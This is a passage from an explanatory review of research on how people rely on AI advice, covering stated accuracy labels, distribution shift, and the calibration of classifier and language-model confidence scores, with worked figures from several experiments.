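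When people couldn't see the accuracy figure, they followed all three advisors about equally often. They lost 4.6 points of accuracy by listening to the poor advisor and gained 10.4 from the good one. Learning the true figure made people follow the poor and middling advisors significantly less often, and the difference remained after the researchers accounted for each person making five decisions. Learning the figure had no significant effect on how often people followed the good advisor.

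People's expectations explain the pattern well. When asked how many of the AI's five answers were right, uninformed participants, who had seen no accuracy figure, guessed 2.7 to 2.9 on average, whichever advisor they had used. That is 54% to 58%, close to the truth for the good advisor and far too high for the poor one. To check that these guesses weren't just justifications after the fact, Bhattacharya and colleagues asked smaller groups to guess before they saw any advice, and offered $1.50 for a correct guess. The median was still three out of five. But asking the question first significantly changed how often people followed the poor advisor, so their reliance on it was not very stable.

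The benefit of knowing the truth about the poor advisor is less secure than the 4.6-point loss suggests. Informed and uninformed people finished with almost the same accuracy, 25.1% and 25.5%. The informed group lost less because it had started lower, at 25.5% against 30.1%, before anyone had seen any advice. The researchers rightly compare each group with its own starting point, but a group that starts lower also has less to lose by taking poor advice. Each advisor also rests on only five episodes, and those of the poor advisor happened to be hard for people too. (The paper describes the informed group's tiny change as a gain, although the before and after rates it lists show a slight drop.)

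The other experiment varied the model's actual accuracy along with the stated figure. In *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (Loconte, Monaro and colleagues, 2025), 373 people judged ten written accounts of events such as an operation or a car accident, half of them containing lies. A fictitious AI's verdict appeared on a slider that ran from a confident "lie" through an undecided middle to a confident "truth", and participants gave their own verdicts on another slider. One group read that the AI was 54% accurate, the other 89%. Both labels were true, because the researchers arranged the verdicts to be right about as often as stated.

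People's answers stayed closer to the 89% model's verdicts. On a scale of 0 to 100, when the model called an account a lie, their answers were on average 17 points more trusting than the verdict with the 89% model and 22 points more trusting with the 54% model. When it called an account true, their answers were 3 and 8 points more suspicious, respectively. Because the 89% model also gave better verdicts, the design can't show how much of this difference came from the stated figure. Participants got no feedback, and people are generally poor at spotting lies, so the figure was probably the main clue they had.

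People using the 89% model separated lies from truths well, but not nearly as well as the model did alone. The chance of rating a randomly chosen true account as more truthful than a randomly chosen lie was 0.76 for the people and 0.90 for the model. With the 54% model, it was 0.57 for the people and 0.54 for the model, a difference that was not significant. As in the face experiment, people relied too little on a model they had been told was highly accurate.

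The gap between people's judgments and the 89% model's widened as the model grew more confident, particularly when it classified someone as lying. Loconte and colleagues had expected the opposite. They interpret the result as a dislike of confident accusations, but part of it may be arithmetic. Someone who always moves halfway from the middle of the scale to the AI's verdict follows the AI equally each time, but ends up 5 points from a verdict of 60 and 20 points from a verdict of 90. The arithmetic doesn't explain why the gap was so much larger for accusations than for verdicts of truth. That difference fits the idea that people hesitate to call someone a liar.

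The experiment also showed that some people barely notice the number. At the end, participants had to pick the model's accuracy from six options. Of the 427 who had passed an earlier attention check, 52 (about one in eight) chose wrongly. The researchers left them out of the main analysis, but a seller's customers will include people like them, and a false figure can't mislead someone who hasn't noticed it.

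### From a stated figure to a decision weight

Even people who notice a figure may not act on it at face value. Prospect theory, a psychological theory of how people choose between risky options, describes this with a weighting function. It converts a probability p into a decision weight w(p), which is how much that probability counts in a person's choice:

w(p) = p^γ / (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ)

The number γ sets the shape of the curve. At γ = 1 the weight equals the probability. Below 1, small probabilities count for more than they should and large ones for less. With γ set at 0.75 for illustration, the calculation for a stated accuracy of 60% runs as follows:

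- 0.6^0.75 = 0.682 and 0.4^0.75 = 0.503, which add up to 1.185
- 1.185^(1/0.75) = 1.254
- w(0.6) = 0.682 / 1.254 = 0.54

The same steps for 90% give 0.924 / 1.138 = 0.81. People with this curve treat a 60% chance as if it were 54% and a 90% chance as if it were 81%, so they discount the higher figure by more percentage points.

That discount does little to protect people from a false label. If a seller describes a 60% model as 90% accurate, the weight people give it rises from 54% to 81%. The label overstates accuracy by 30 points, and the discount reduces the effect on the weight only to 27. The result depends little on the exact value of γ. *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (2025) applies the same function to the probabilities that a model reports and uses γ = 0.71 as an illustration. At that value, the two weights are 53% and 79%, a difference of 26 points.

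Researchers usually find γ by experiment, and 0.75 is only an example, so these weights do not measure how any particular group of users would respond to an accuracy label. A decision weight also differs from a belief, so someone might fully believe that a model is right 90% of the time and still act as cautiously as if the chance were 81%. The curve alone cannot explain why people overrule a better model. Because it always rises, people who apply it to both the model's accuracy and their own should still choose the better source. But a person who treats a stated 90% as 81% and takes their own 85% at face value will overrule a model that is more accurate than they are.

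*Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* proposes correcting for the weighting curve by applying its inverse. The system would first calculate a calibrated probability, then display the number that leads people to give that probability its proper weight. With γ at 0.75, a prediction with a 60% chance of being right would be displayed as about 67%. The method is meant for probabilities attached to individual predictions. Applied to a headline accuracy figure, it would deliberately overstate accuracy and mislead anyone who took the number literally or used it to compare two systems.

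The function also gives different results for "80% correct" and "20% incorrect", although they describe the same model. It weights an 80% chance of being right at 71%, but weights a 20% chance of being wrong at 25%, which leaves 75% for being right. On this calculation alone, stating the error rate would make the model look slightly better. That prediction may not hold, because prospect theory allows different values of γ for gains and losses, and a stated error rate draws attention to the losses. The labels in the face and lie-detection experiments all gave the share of correct answers, so those results may not apply to a system whose maker advertises a low error rate.

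### Making the number easier to understand

If people underuse accurate models because percentages mean little to them, a clearer explanation should help. In their loan experiment with 281 participants, He and colleagues tested this by showing 102 people the 75% figure with a comparison. These people were told that the system was about as reliable as a five-day weather forecast, the punctuality of French trains, or the AstraZeneca vaccine's protection against covid. Other groups read a plain 75% or no figure. Research on medical risk had found that comparisons with familiar things can help people grasp a probability.

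The comparisons did not improve reliance, even among people who described themselves as less comfortable with numbers. A second experiment gave each of 248 people comparisons from several topics, in case the first result had depended on how someone felt about trains or vaccines. It also found no improvement. Where the comparisons worked as intended, people reported somewhat more trust in the system but didn't behave differently.

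The comparisons may have explained very little. Plenty of people don't know how punctual French trains are, and participants rated their familiarity with the subjects at only 3.4 out of 5 on average. The researchers also tested only one figure, 75%, which they chose because following a system with that accuracy still carries some risk. (The system was slightly less accurate than that on the ten loans in the experiment.) An explanation might have a larger effect for a very high or very low figure.

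He and colleagues conclude instead that people understood the system's accuracy well enough but overestimated their own. In their pilot study, twenty people who judged the loans without advice were right only 43% of the time, worse than a coin toss, and only 20% of the time on the cases the researchers had expected to be hard. Almost anyone in that position would have done better by accepting every recommendation. However, the researchers did not ask participants in the experiments how good they thought they were, so the explanation is an inference from their behavior.

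The lie-detection experiments support the idea that people discount an AI's advice partly because they overrate their own judgment. Participants in the game-show study were on average about 62% confident in their own answers, but only 35% of those answers were right. Loconte and colleagues asked people to compare themselves with the AI on a scale from 1 (the AI was better) to 10 (they were better). Those who had read that the AI was 89% accurate gave an average of 5.95, slightly in their own favor. People who rated themselves higher also moved further from the AI's verdicts.

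*Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) measured both people's beliefs about an AI's accuracy and their confidence in their own judgment. Participants looked at 160 photographs and estimated the chance that the person shown was over 21, with recommendations from an AI. On a scale from 0 to 1, the weight they gave the AI was 0.034 higher for every ten points of accuracy they believed it had, and 0.028 lower for every ten points of confidence in their own first estimate. These are correlations, so they don't prove that changing a belief would change the weight. If the relationships are causal, a false label that added 30 points to someone's belief about the AI's accuracy would raise the AI's weight by about 0.10, while overconfidence of 27 points, the size found in the game-show study, would lower it by about 0.08. Overconfidence would then offset most of a false label's effect on people who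 greatly overrate themselves, but it would also lead them to make too little use of a model that really was highly accurate.

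## Do people notice when the data have changed?

In the experiments described so far, researchers controlled what people read about a model or which of its predictions they saw. Once a model is in use, its accuracy can also fall because the cases have changed. Two papers from 2021 examined how people respond when that happens, and their results seem to conflict.

Chiang and Yin (2021), in *You'd Better Stop!*, studied how people rely on machine learning models under covariate shift, when the mix of inputs changes but the correct answers don't. According to Lai, Carton and colleagues (2022), in *Human-AI Collaboration via Conditional Delegation*, they found that people relied on the model more for out-of-distribution cases, those unlike its training data, even though it was less accurate there. This is worse than not noticing the shift, which would presumably leave reliance unchanged. Liu,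 Lai and Tan (2021), in *Understanding the Effect of Out-of-distribution Examples and Interactive Explanations*, describe the participants as aware of the shift. If they were, they may have relied on the model more because unusual cases made them doubt themselves more than they doubted the model.

Liu and colleagues ran their own experiments, and in two of three tasks people agreed with the model less on out-of-distribution cases.

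### Younger defendants and shorter biographies

About a third of the experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed used a simulated AI system. Liu and colleagues instead trained real models and gave them cases of a kind missing from their training data. One model predicted whether a defendant released before trial would be rearrested or fail to appear in court, using records of 40,551 people from a US Justice Department data set called ICPSR. Another predicted whether a defendant would reoffend within two years, using 7,214 records from the COMPAS data set. A third predicted which of five professions, such as surgeon or teacher, a person had, using a short online biography.

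The pretrial model was trained only on defendants aged 25 or over, the reoffending model only on those aged 26 or over, and the profession model only on biographies of at least 281 characters. Liu and colleagues tested each model on cases inside and outside these limits. They had picked the cut-offs that made accuracy fall the most, so most other splits of the same data would have produced a smaller drop.

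For each task, 1,296 people recruited on Mechanical Turk were split into six groups, and each person judged ten cases like the training data and ten unlike it. Three groups saw the model's prediction with every case, along with highlights showing which facts or words had influenced it. The other three groups answered without help, and one of them had never encountered the model. The human accuracy figures in this table come from that group.

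| Task | Cases | People alone | Model alone | Agreement with the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrial violation | 25 and over | 60.9% | 68.4% | |
| | Under 25 | 55.9% | 55.0% | About 10 points lower |
| Reoffending | 26 and over | 60.0% | 65.5% | |
| | Under 26 | 54.5% | 56.1% | About 10 points lower |
| Profession | 281 characters or more | 63.5% | 84.1% | |
| | Under 281 characters | 68.4% | 76.6% | Slightly higher, usually by less than 2 points |

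For pretrial violations, agreement was significantly lower for younger defendants in all six groups. For reoffending, it was significantly lower in four groups. Agreement rose slightly for short biographies, but the rise was significant in only one group.

People working with the model did not outperform it on the out-of-distribution cases in any task. Liu and colleagues had hoped they would, because people might spot patterns that no longer applied. With younger defendants, people who saw the predictions were about as accurate as the model, but so were people who had no help.

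### Agreement among people who never saw the model

Liu and colleagues infer from the lower agreement that people seem to recognize that the model is more likely to be wrong about younger defendants. But agreement also fell significantly, in both sets of court records, among people who had never encountered the model and so can't have noticed anything about its predictions. Their own answers matched the model's less often when the defendant was young.

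The published figures allow an estimate of how much people agreed with the pretrial model without seeing it. For older defendants, Liu and colleagues report no clear difference between how often people matched the model's correct predictions and how often they matched its wrong ones. If both shares equal g, the accuracy of people working alone is

0.684g + 0.316(1 − g) = 0.609

which gives a g of about 0.80. People who knew nothing about the model therefore gave the same answer for roughly 80% of older defendants. If their mistakes had been independent of the model's, the figure would have been 54%. Both were probably relying on the same few facts, such as earlier arrests and missed court dates. Younger defendants have had less time to acquire a record, which may be why people and the model diverged more on them.

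A better test is whether seeing a prediction changed people's answers. For younger defendants in the pretrial data, all three groups that saw the predictions gave answers matching the wrong ones significantly more often than people who had never encountered the model. The same was true of at least two of the three groups in the reoffending data. So the model still led people into mistakes on cases its training had not covered. These mistakes did not measurably lower people's overall accuracy in either task, presumably because the model's correct predictions also led some people to correct answers.

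### Can both results be right?

Agreement can fall while reliance rises. Suppose people working alone would match the model on 80% of older defendants and 70% of younger ones. When they see its predictions, they switch to its answer in 20% of disagreements about older defendants and 30% of disagreements about younger ones. Their final agreement is then

- older defendants: 80 + 0.20 × 20 = 84%
- younger defendants: 70 + 0.30 × 30 = 79%

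Agreement with the model is five points lower for younger defendants, even though people who first disagree with the model switch to its answer 1.5 times as often as they do for other defendants. The switching rates here are invented. Liu and colleagues showed people the prediction together with the case, so they had no first answers from which to calculate how often people switched.

Something similar may have happened in the reoffending data. All three groups that answered without help agreed with the model significantly less on younger defendants, but only one of the three groups that saw its predictions did. If the predictions narrowed this gap, they must have influenced people more on younger defendants, for whom the model was less accurate, as in Chiang and Yin's result. This is weak evidence, because the other two groups may also have agreed with the model less on younger defendants,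 even though the difference was not statistically significant.

The profession task needs a separate explanation. Liu and colleagues suggest that people turned to the model because short biographies left them unsure. This is based partly on a pilot study in which 15 students, thinking aloud as they worked, sounded more confident about professions than about defendants. But the main experiment did not measure how sure people felt about each case, and people working alone were more accurate on short biographies than on long ones. They may still have felt less sure, but the results can be explained without assuming so. If people and the model made mistakes independently, they would agree on about 55% of long biographies and 54% of short ones, since people got better as the model got worse. There was therefore little reason to expect agreement to fall.

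Relying on the model for short biographies was also sensible, since its accuracy was still eight percentage points higher than that of people working alone. For younger defendants, people and the model were about equally accurate, so how often people followed it made little difference. The model did not become clearly worse than its users in any of the three tasks, which is when failing to notice a change in the data would do the most harm.

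Feedback probably can't explain the difference between the papers. Liu and colleagues revealed the right answers only for a handful of training examples at the start. An individual would have learned very little even from feedback on every case. The pretrial model would be right on about 6.8 of ten older defendants and 5.5 of ten younger ones, a difference of 1.3 with a standard error of about 2.2. Someone could suspect the drop in accuracy only by thinking about what the model's training data might have left out.

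People's own certainty is therefore the most plausible link between the two papers. If unfamiliar cases make people less sure of themselves, they may rely more on the model just when its accuracy falls. Lu and Yin have directly tested how certainty affects reliance.

### Judging a model by agreement

In Lu and Yin's speed-dating experiments, people who knew nothing about a model's accuracy relied on it more if it had agreed with their confident answers. Lu and Yin think this is because people treat those answers as correct and count the model's disagreements as mistakes. To find suitable cases, they had 315 people predict the outcomes of speed dates and rate their confidence. The opening 20 tasks in their first experiment were all cases where most people felt sure and at least 80% gave the same answer. That answer was wrong on six of the 20.

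The three versions of the model were equally accurate but made different mistakes on these tasks. One always gave the popular answer, so it failed all six tasks where that answer was wrong. The version that agreed with people least got those six right and made its mistakes on tasks that most people could do. People then did ten tasks on which most felt unsure, and every version gave identical predictions. They relied least on the version that had agreed with them least, although they could have learned the most from it. Its switch fraction was about half a standard deviation (a measure of how much individuals vary) lower than that of the most agreeable version, and its agreement fraction was about a third of a standard deviation lower. People also rated the more agreeable versions as more accurate, competent and reliable.

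So people judged the model on cases they felt sure about, then applied that judgment to cases of a different kind. In this experiment the model was right 70% of the time on both, so the overall estimate of its accuracy could carry over without harm, but after a real shift it might not. Lu and Yin warn that people may overgeneralize in this way when a model does better on some kinds of data than on others.

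In the second experiment, where people learned the model's score on the first 20 tasks, that score mattered more than how often the model had agreed with them. The agreement fraction was about 0.4 standard deviations higher after a score of 80% than after 50%. If anything, people followed the 80% model slightly less when it had agreed with them more, although they rated it as more competent. Lu and Yin suggest that people doubted their own ability when a model that often disagreed with them still scored 80%. The feedback corrected people's reliance on agreement but could still mislead them, because the score described tasks they felt sure about and they used it to decide whether to follow the model on the others.

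Lu and Yin's third experiment had 402 participants, who received no feedback. Each saw a model that matched the majority's answer on 8 of 12 tasks and was right on 10. Lu and Yin varied whether the agreements came mostly on cases where people tend to feel sure or on cases where they tend to feel unsure, and they varied the disagreements in the same way.

Disagreements on cases people felt sure about reduced their later reliance on the model by a bit over a quarter of a standard deviation when the earlier agreements had also come on such cases, but made no detectable difference when the agreements had come on cases people felt unsure about. Lu and Yin infer that people who feel a task is beyond them may not react strongly enough when a model contradicts something they are sure of. This tendency could also help explain Chiang and Yin's result, if people found the out-of-distribution cases difficult.

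This experiment provides weaker evidence than the other two. Despite the design, average agreement with the model ranged from 6.6 to 8.3 tasks across the groups. To make the groups comparable, Lu and Yin analyzed only the 308 people who had agreed with the model on at most eight tasks. Selecting people by their answers can undo the benefit of random assignment, because the people left in each group may differ in other ways.

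### A drop that agreement doesn't reveal

A small example shows what this rule of thumb can miss. An insurance clerk reviews 100 claims a week with a model's help and decides whether each is fraudulent. Half the claims are clear to the clerk, who gets 90% of them right, and half are unclear, with 60% right. The model is right on 90% of the clear claims and 80% of the unclear ones. Then the mix of claims changes, and the model's accuracy on the unclear ones falls to 50%. If the clerk and the model make mistakes independently within each type of claim, the figures are:

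| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Model's accuracy on clear claims | 90% | 90% |
| Agreement with the clerk's first answer on clear claims | 82% | 82% |
| Model's accuracy on unclear claims | 80% | 50% |
| Agreement with the clerk's first answer on unclear claims | 56% | 50% |
| Model's overall accuracy | 85% | 70% |

A clerk who judges the model by the clear claims sees no change. On the unclear claims, a clerk working alone is right 60% of the time. Following the model used to raise that to 80%, but now lowers it to 50%. A clerk who keeps following the model on these claims makes five more mistakes a week than one who ignores it.

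Counting agreement on the unclear claims as well would hardly help. It falls from 28 claims a week to 25, which is within the normal variation from one week to the next. Distinguishing the two rates reliably would take about a thousand unclear claims from before the change and another thousand from after it. The reason is that a person with accuracy h on yes-or-no questions sees only part of any change in the model's accuracy:

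change in agreement = (2h − 1) × change in the model's accuracy

When the clerk's own accuracy is 90%, the clerk's agreement with the model changes by four-fifths as much as the model's accuracy does. At 60% it changes by one-fifth as much, and at 50% it doesn't change at all. If the model's 30-point drop had affected the clear claims instead, agreement on those claims would have fallen by 24 points, or 12 claims a week, and the clerk would probably have noticed. Agreement is therefore least informative about the model's accuracy on the cases where people most need advice.

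The formula assumes that the clerk and the model make mistakes independently. If both look for the same signs of fraud and fraudsters learn to avoid those signs, both will approve the same false claims. Their agreement will stay high, or even rise, as both become less accurate. Agreement therefore doesn't protect the clerk against this kind of change, called concept shift, even on claims that seem clear.

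### Mistakes that users can see

People do notice poor performance when they can judge the output for themselves. Lai and colleagues describe using a model to flag toxic comments on a Reddit forum. The volunteer moderators asked them to turn it off because it flagged too many harmless comments. The moderators could recognize a false alarm by reading the flagged comment. Toxic comments the model missed would have been much harder to notice, since nothing drew attention to them.

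The same paper tested whether people can work out where to trust a model before it goes into use. In an experiment, 240 Mechanical Turk workers searched comments by keyword and then listed words for which they would trust the model's verdict. Some had a model trained on data from the same community, and others had one trained on different data. In both cases, following the model only on comments containing the listed words raised its precision, the share of flagged comments that were toxic. But with the model trained on different data, the result was still no better than flagging every comment that contained a listed word, without a model.

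These participants could see many predictions together and could read the comments as well as the model could. When data are harder to interpret, people may miss an unusual case even with help. In a health study, *Reliable and Trustworthy Machine Learning for Health Using Dataset Shift Detection* (2021), participants saw a score that reflected whether an input resembled the model's training data. They learned to tell familiar inputs from unfamiliar ones, but did best with images and worst with motion data, which the researchers think people find less intuitive.

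Professionals might do better than crowd workers, since a judge who has dealt with many young defendants may know how they differ from older ones. There is little evidence, because 20 of the 22 experiments in Raees and Papangelis's review used lay people or crowd workers. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their participants lacked a judge's experience, but point out that judges also find it hard to predict who will reoffend.

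## Confidence scores and confident wording that overstate accuracy

A stated accuracy gives users one figure for every case. Many systems also indicate confidence in each output, either with a score beside a prediction or through the assured wording of a chatbot's answer. Unlike the single figure, these signals could show users which cases the system is likely to get wrong. That works only if high confidence goes with correct answers, and a shift in the data can make this untrue without any visible sign.

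### Measuring a model's calibration

A model is calibrated if its scores match how often it is right. Of 100 outputs marked 90%, about 90 should be correct. If only 75 are, the model is overconfident at that level, and if 98 are, it is underconfident. (Calibrated trust, by contrast, is a property of the user.)

The usual measure is expected calibration error, or ECE. Researchers sort a model's N outputs into bins with similar scores, find the gap in each bin between the average score and the share correct, and average the gaps, with more weight on larger bins:

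ECE = Σ (number in bin / N) × |average score in bin − share correct in bin|

Suppose a model assigns 90% confidence to 100 outputs and gets 75 of them right, then assigns 60% confidence to another 100 and gets 60 right. The gaps between confidence and accuracy are 15 points and zero. Each group is half of the outputs, so the expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.5 × 15 + 0.5 × 0 = 7.5 points.

Confidence scores can have a low ECE without being useful. Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, point out that a model can reach a perfect ECE by giving every output the same score, equal to its overall accuracy. The 89% model from the office example would be perfectly calibrated on its test data if it marked everything 89%, but its scores wouldn't help anyone decide when to overrule it. In the office, where it is right 74% of the time, its ECE would be 15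 points. If it instead marked easy cases 95% and hard ones 65%, it would be calibrated in both places, because its success rate on each type of case is the same in both. So good scores can stay calibrated when the mix of cases changes. They become miscalibrated when the model's success rate changes on cases that it scores the same way as before, or when it is given cases unlike any in its training data.

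Under distribution shift, confidence scores usually overstate accuracy. A typical classifier converts its raw outputs into percentages that add up to 100 across the categories it was trained on. A model trained only on cats and dogs therefore divides the full 100% between "cat" and "dog", even when the picture shows a squirrel. The percentages depend on how strongly the picture matches features that separated cats from dogs in training. The calculation doesn't measure how unfamiliar the picture is, so scores often stay high on unfamiliar inputs while accuracy falls.

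Developers can correct the scores after training. A common method, temperature scaling, divides all the model's raw outputs by one number, chosen so that the scores match the model's accuracy on held-out data. But like a stated accuracy, this correction may not hold on data that differ from the held-out data.

### From distorted photographs to current models

Ovadia and colleagues tested such corrections on images from ImageNet and CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten categories. They distorted the images in 16 ways, including blurring, at five strengths each. Each cell in the table below gives the median ECE across the distortions, in percentage points, followed by the level that a quarter of the distortions exceeded.

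| Method | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 12.7; 28.8 | 10.2; 16.4 |
| Temperature scaling | 4.9; 18.0 | 7.2; 12.9 |
| Average of ten separately trained networks | 3.7; 11.0 | 3.2; 5.3 |

Calibration got worse as the distortions grew stronger, with every method tested. Averaging several networks worked best, probably because separately trained networks tend to give different answers for unfamiliar pictures, which lowers the average score. Temperature scaling improved calibration on pictures but worsened it for a model that predicted clicks on online ads. After the researchers scrambled some of the input data, the median ECE was 11.3 points with temperature scaling and 9.7 without it. In another test, classifiers trained on ten classes of bacteria were given DNA sequences from those ten and from 60 others. Even with the best method, fewer than 65% of the outputs with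 scores of 90% or more were correct.

These networks are old and small by current standards, but calibration remains a problem for much more capable models. *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) attributes much of the overconfidence of language models to tests and training rewards that count each answer only as right or wrong. Under that scoring, guessing gets a higher average score than admitting uncertainty. But a model trained to answer "I don't know" may also withhold things it does know.

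*ConfidenceBench* (2026) asked 15 leading language models 200 multiple-choice questions and had them state their confidence. The most accurate model was not the best calibrated. Newer models were not always better calibrated than older ones, although larger models and longer reasoning generally helped. Two models beat the human tester, while several others had reasonable accuracy but did worse than a calibrated random guesser.

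That last result is possible because of how the benchmark scores confidence. It used the Brier score, which in its simplest form is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong), so lower is better. With four options, someone who guesses at random and always states 25% scores 0.25 × 0.75² + 0.75 × 0.25² = 0.19. A model that is right 70% of the time but always claims certainty scores 0.30. Its answers are far more accurate than the guesser's, but its confidence is 30 percentage points too high and is the same for right and wrong answers.

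Shift also undermines corrections to confidence scores. *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) tests a method for correcting scores without labeled answers. When the researchers fitted the correction on some languages and applied it to others, the ECE was 8 points, against 14 for the raw probabilities the models assigned to their own words. One variant did well on data like those used to fit it, but was worse than no correction when fitted on one set of math problems and applied to another, as temperature scaling was for the ads. *CALIBER* (2026) trained models on math problems to give better confidence estimates before and after reasoning. The improvement carried over to science and trivia questions, but the scores there still differed from the models' actual accuracy.

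Some of the error arises only when a model puts its confidence into words. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) found well-calibrated information about accuracy in the models' internal activity, but the confidence they stated was almost unrelated to it. Adjusting the internal activity so that stated confidence followed this information substantially improved calibration. A user who sees only the stated confidence can't tell whether the model lacked the information or failed to express it.

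### Confidence scores beside accuracy figures

Rechkemmer and Yin tested how people weigh confidence scores when they also know a model's accuracy. Their 1,224 participants did the speed-dating task and saw a score with every prediction. The experiment had eight groups, one for each combination of low or high confidence scores (50–80% or 80–100%), a stated accuracy of 60% or 90%, and an observed accuracy of 55% or 95% on the first 20 tasks. On the last 20 tasks, every group saw the same predictions. After each prediction, participants estimated the chance that it was correct.

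The supplement to the paper gives the effect of each factor as Cohen's d, the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation. These are the values for the last 20 tasks, after people had learned the observed accuracy:

| Measure | High or low confidence | Stated accuracy | Observed accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief that the prediction is correct | 0.56 | 0.27 | 0.45 |
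| Agreement fraction | 0.06 | 0.15 | 0.35 |
| Switch fraction | 0.04 | 0.19 | 0.75 |
| Self-reported trust | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.77 |

High scores made people believe the predictions more, but people followed them no more often. The pattern was similar before the feedback. Among people whose model was right 55% of the time, high scores raised belief by 7.2 points (d = 0.72), while the effect on the switch fraction was 0.15 and could have been chance. Rechkemmer and Yin report one effect of confidence on agreement that just reached significance (p = 0.049), but they ran six such tests on the two behavioral measures, so one such result isn't surprising.

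Rechkemmer and Yin suggest that people treat an accuracy figure as a fact and a confidence score as only an estimate. The effect of confidence scores on belief may be partly an artifact, since people gave their estimates on the same 0-to-1 scale as the score they had just read. In the high-confidence groups with an observed accuracy of 55%, every score was at least 80%, so the feedback screen showed people that the model was severely overconfident. Even so, the experiment found no sign that high scores raised belief less in these groups than in those where the model was right 95% of the time.

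Each person saw either only low confidence scores or only high ones, so the experiment tested whether people follow a generally more confident model more often. It didn't test whether they use the scores to decide when to follow a particular model, which is the main use of a confidence score. Earlier work by Zhang and colleagues, which Rechkemmer and Yin cite, found that people trust a model more on its more confident predictions. Ignoring the scores wasn't foolish here, either, because Rechkemmer and Yin took them from four real models, and in three of these the correlation between confidence and correctness on the 40 tasks was too weak to be significant.

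### When the score is the only guide

Li, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, first tested confidence scores without showing participants an accuracy figure. Participants judged whether a photograph showed New York, Chicago or San Francisco, saw an AI's answer with a confidence percentage, and could then change their answer. The AI was scripted to be right 70% of the time for all three groups, but its average confidence was 60% for one group (underconfident), 70% for another (calibrated) and 80% for the third (overconfident). Each group had 42 people, who practiced on ten photographs without feedback before judging the 30 that counted.

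Only 26% of the people with the overconfident AI recognized it as overconfident, and 29% of those with the underconfident AI recognized it as underconfident. Most thought the confidence scores were about right. They had little chance of noticing the error, because even someone who checked all ten practice answers would have had to spot the difference between seven right answers and eight.

People switched to the AI's answer in about 70% of disagreements when the AI was overconfident, 57% when it was calibrated and 40% when it was underconfident. Li and colleagues report that people adopted wrong advice at a rate of 41% with the overconfident AI and 28% with the calibrated one. These rates seem to be shares of the switches people made, rather than of all wrong advice, since the rate was still 30% with the underconfident AI, which people followed much less. Using the AI improved people's accuracy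 by 11.9 points with calibrated scores and 7.2 with overconfident ones.

The published rates also allow an estimate of how many answers the advice corrected and how many it spoiled. With the overconfident AI, people switched to its answer on 26.8% of the 21 photographs it got right, or 5.6 corrections each. Their net gain was 7.2% of 30, or 2.2 answers, so the advice must have spoiled about 3.5 answers that had been right. The same calculation for every group gives this table, in which the last three rows come from a second experiment with another 126 people:

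| AI's scores | Recognized the miscalibration | Answers corrected | Answers spoiled | Gain in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Underconfident | 29% | 3.5 | 1.5 | 6.5 points |
| Calibrated | – | 5.7 | 2.1 | 11.9 points |
| Overconfident | 26% | 5.6 | 3.5 | 7.2 points |
| Underconfident, with warning and feedback | 76% | 4.1 | 2.0 | 7.0 points |
| Calibrated, with notice and feedback | – | 5.7 | 2.0 | 12.5 points |
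| Overconfident, with warning and feedback | 74% | 4.1 | 1.7 | 8.0 points |

Raising the scores from calibrated to overconfident led people to change more right answers to wrong ones, but not to correct more of their mistakes. People working alone were right about 65% of the time, so they probably had only about seven mistakes to correct on the photographs the AI got right, and with calibrated scores they already corrected most of these.

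In the second experiment, Li and colleagues told people before the practice round whether their AI was underconfident, calibrated or overconfident. They also revealed whether each practice answer was right and, at the end, how accurate the AI had been. About three-quarters of the people with miscalibrated scores then recognized the problem, but they gained hardly more from the AI than people who had received no warning. With the overconfident AI, the warning and feedback prevented about half of the spoiled answers but also about a quarter of the corrections, and the two effects nearly canceled out.

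Learning that the underconfident AI was better than its scores suggested should have made people follow it more. But they switched to its predictions only slightly more often, and their trust in those predictions was lower than in the first experiment, at 4.4 on a seven-point scale against 5.0. Li and colleagues suggest that people judge an AI as they would a coworker, taking overconfidence for arrogance and underconfidence for a lack of skill. Seeing the AI make mistakes can't fully explain the lower trust, because people with the calibrated AI got the same kind of feedback and kept about the same level of trust.

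The warning was also crude. The researchers told people that the AI was overconfident and gave the example of a system that reports 90% confidence but is right 70% of the time, a gap twice as large as the real one. People told to subtract ten points from every score might have done better. Because the warning came with the feedback, the experiment can't show what effect either would have had alone. Comparisons between the two experiments are also less reliable than comparisons within each one, because the researchers didn't randomly assign people to one experiment or the other.

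The second experiment helps explain why confidence scores mattered so much to Li and colleagues' participants and so little to Rechkemmer and Yin's. Once people had a warning and accuracy feedback, the level of the scores no longer made a difference: they switched in 46% of disagreements with the overconfident AI and 45% with the underconfident one. This fits Rechkemmer and Yin's suggestion that confidence influences people most when they have no other measure of performance, as is usually the case for someone reading a chatbot's answer.

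### Confident and wrong, or hesitant and right

Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues (2026), in *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, varied an AI's stated confidence from answer to answer. They gave 184 people 20 logic puzzles with five options each. After answering, participants saw a scripted AI's answer, labeled high, medium or low confidence, and could revise their own. The AI was right on half of the puzzles, about twice the rate of unaided people in a pilot study.

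The researchers called advice calibrated if it was right with high confidence or wrong with low confidence, and miscalibrated if it was right with low confidence or wrong with high confidence. People's accuracy rose by 20 points on puzzles with calibrated advice and by 2 points on those with miscalibrated advice. People accepted more wrong advice when it was labeled high-confidence and rejected more correct advice when it was labeled low-confidence. The second effect was especially harmful because they were rejecting an advisor much more accurate than themselves.

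But calibration usually describes a whole set of outputs. A perfectly calibrated model is wrong on one in ten of the outputs it marks 90%, and Fregosi and colleagues' definition would count each of those errors as miscalibrated. Their 20-point and 2-point gains compare cases where the confidence label matched whether the advice was correct with cases where it didn't. The gains show that people follow labels, but they don't measure how much a miscalibrated system would harm its users overall. The two kinds of advice also appeared on different puzzles, in the same order for everyone, so the puzzles themselves could explain some of the difference.

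Participants also rated the usefulness of each piece of advice from one to four. High-confidence advice averaged 2.48 and low-confidence advice 1.87. The difference between calibrated and miscalibrated advice was much smaller, at 2.21 against 2.09. A developer who tuned a system to such ratings would therefore have more reason to raise the system's confidence than to calibrate it.

### Reading confidence from prose

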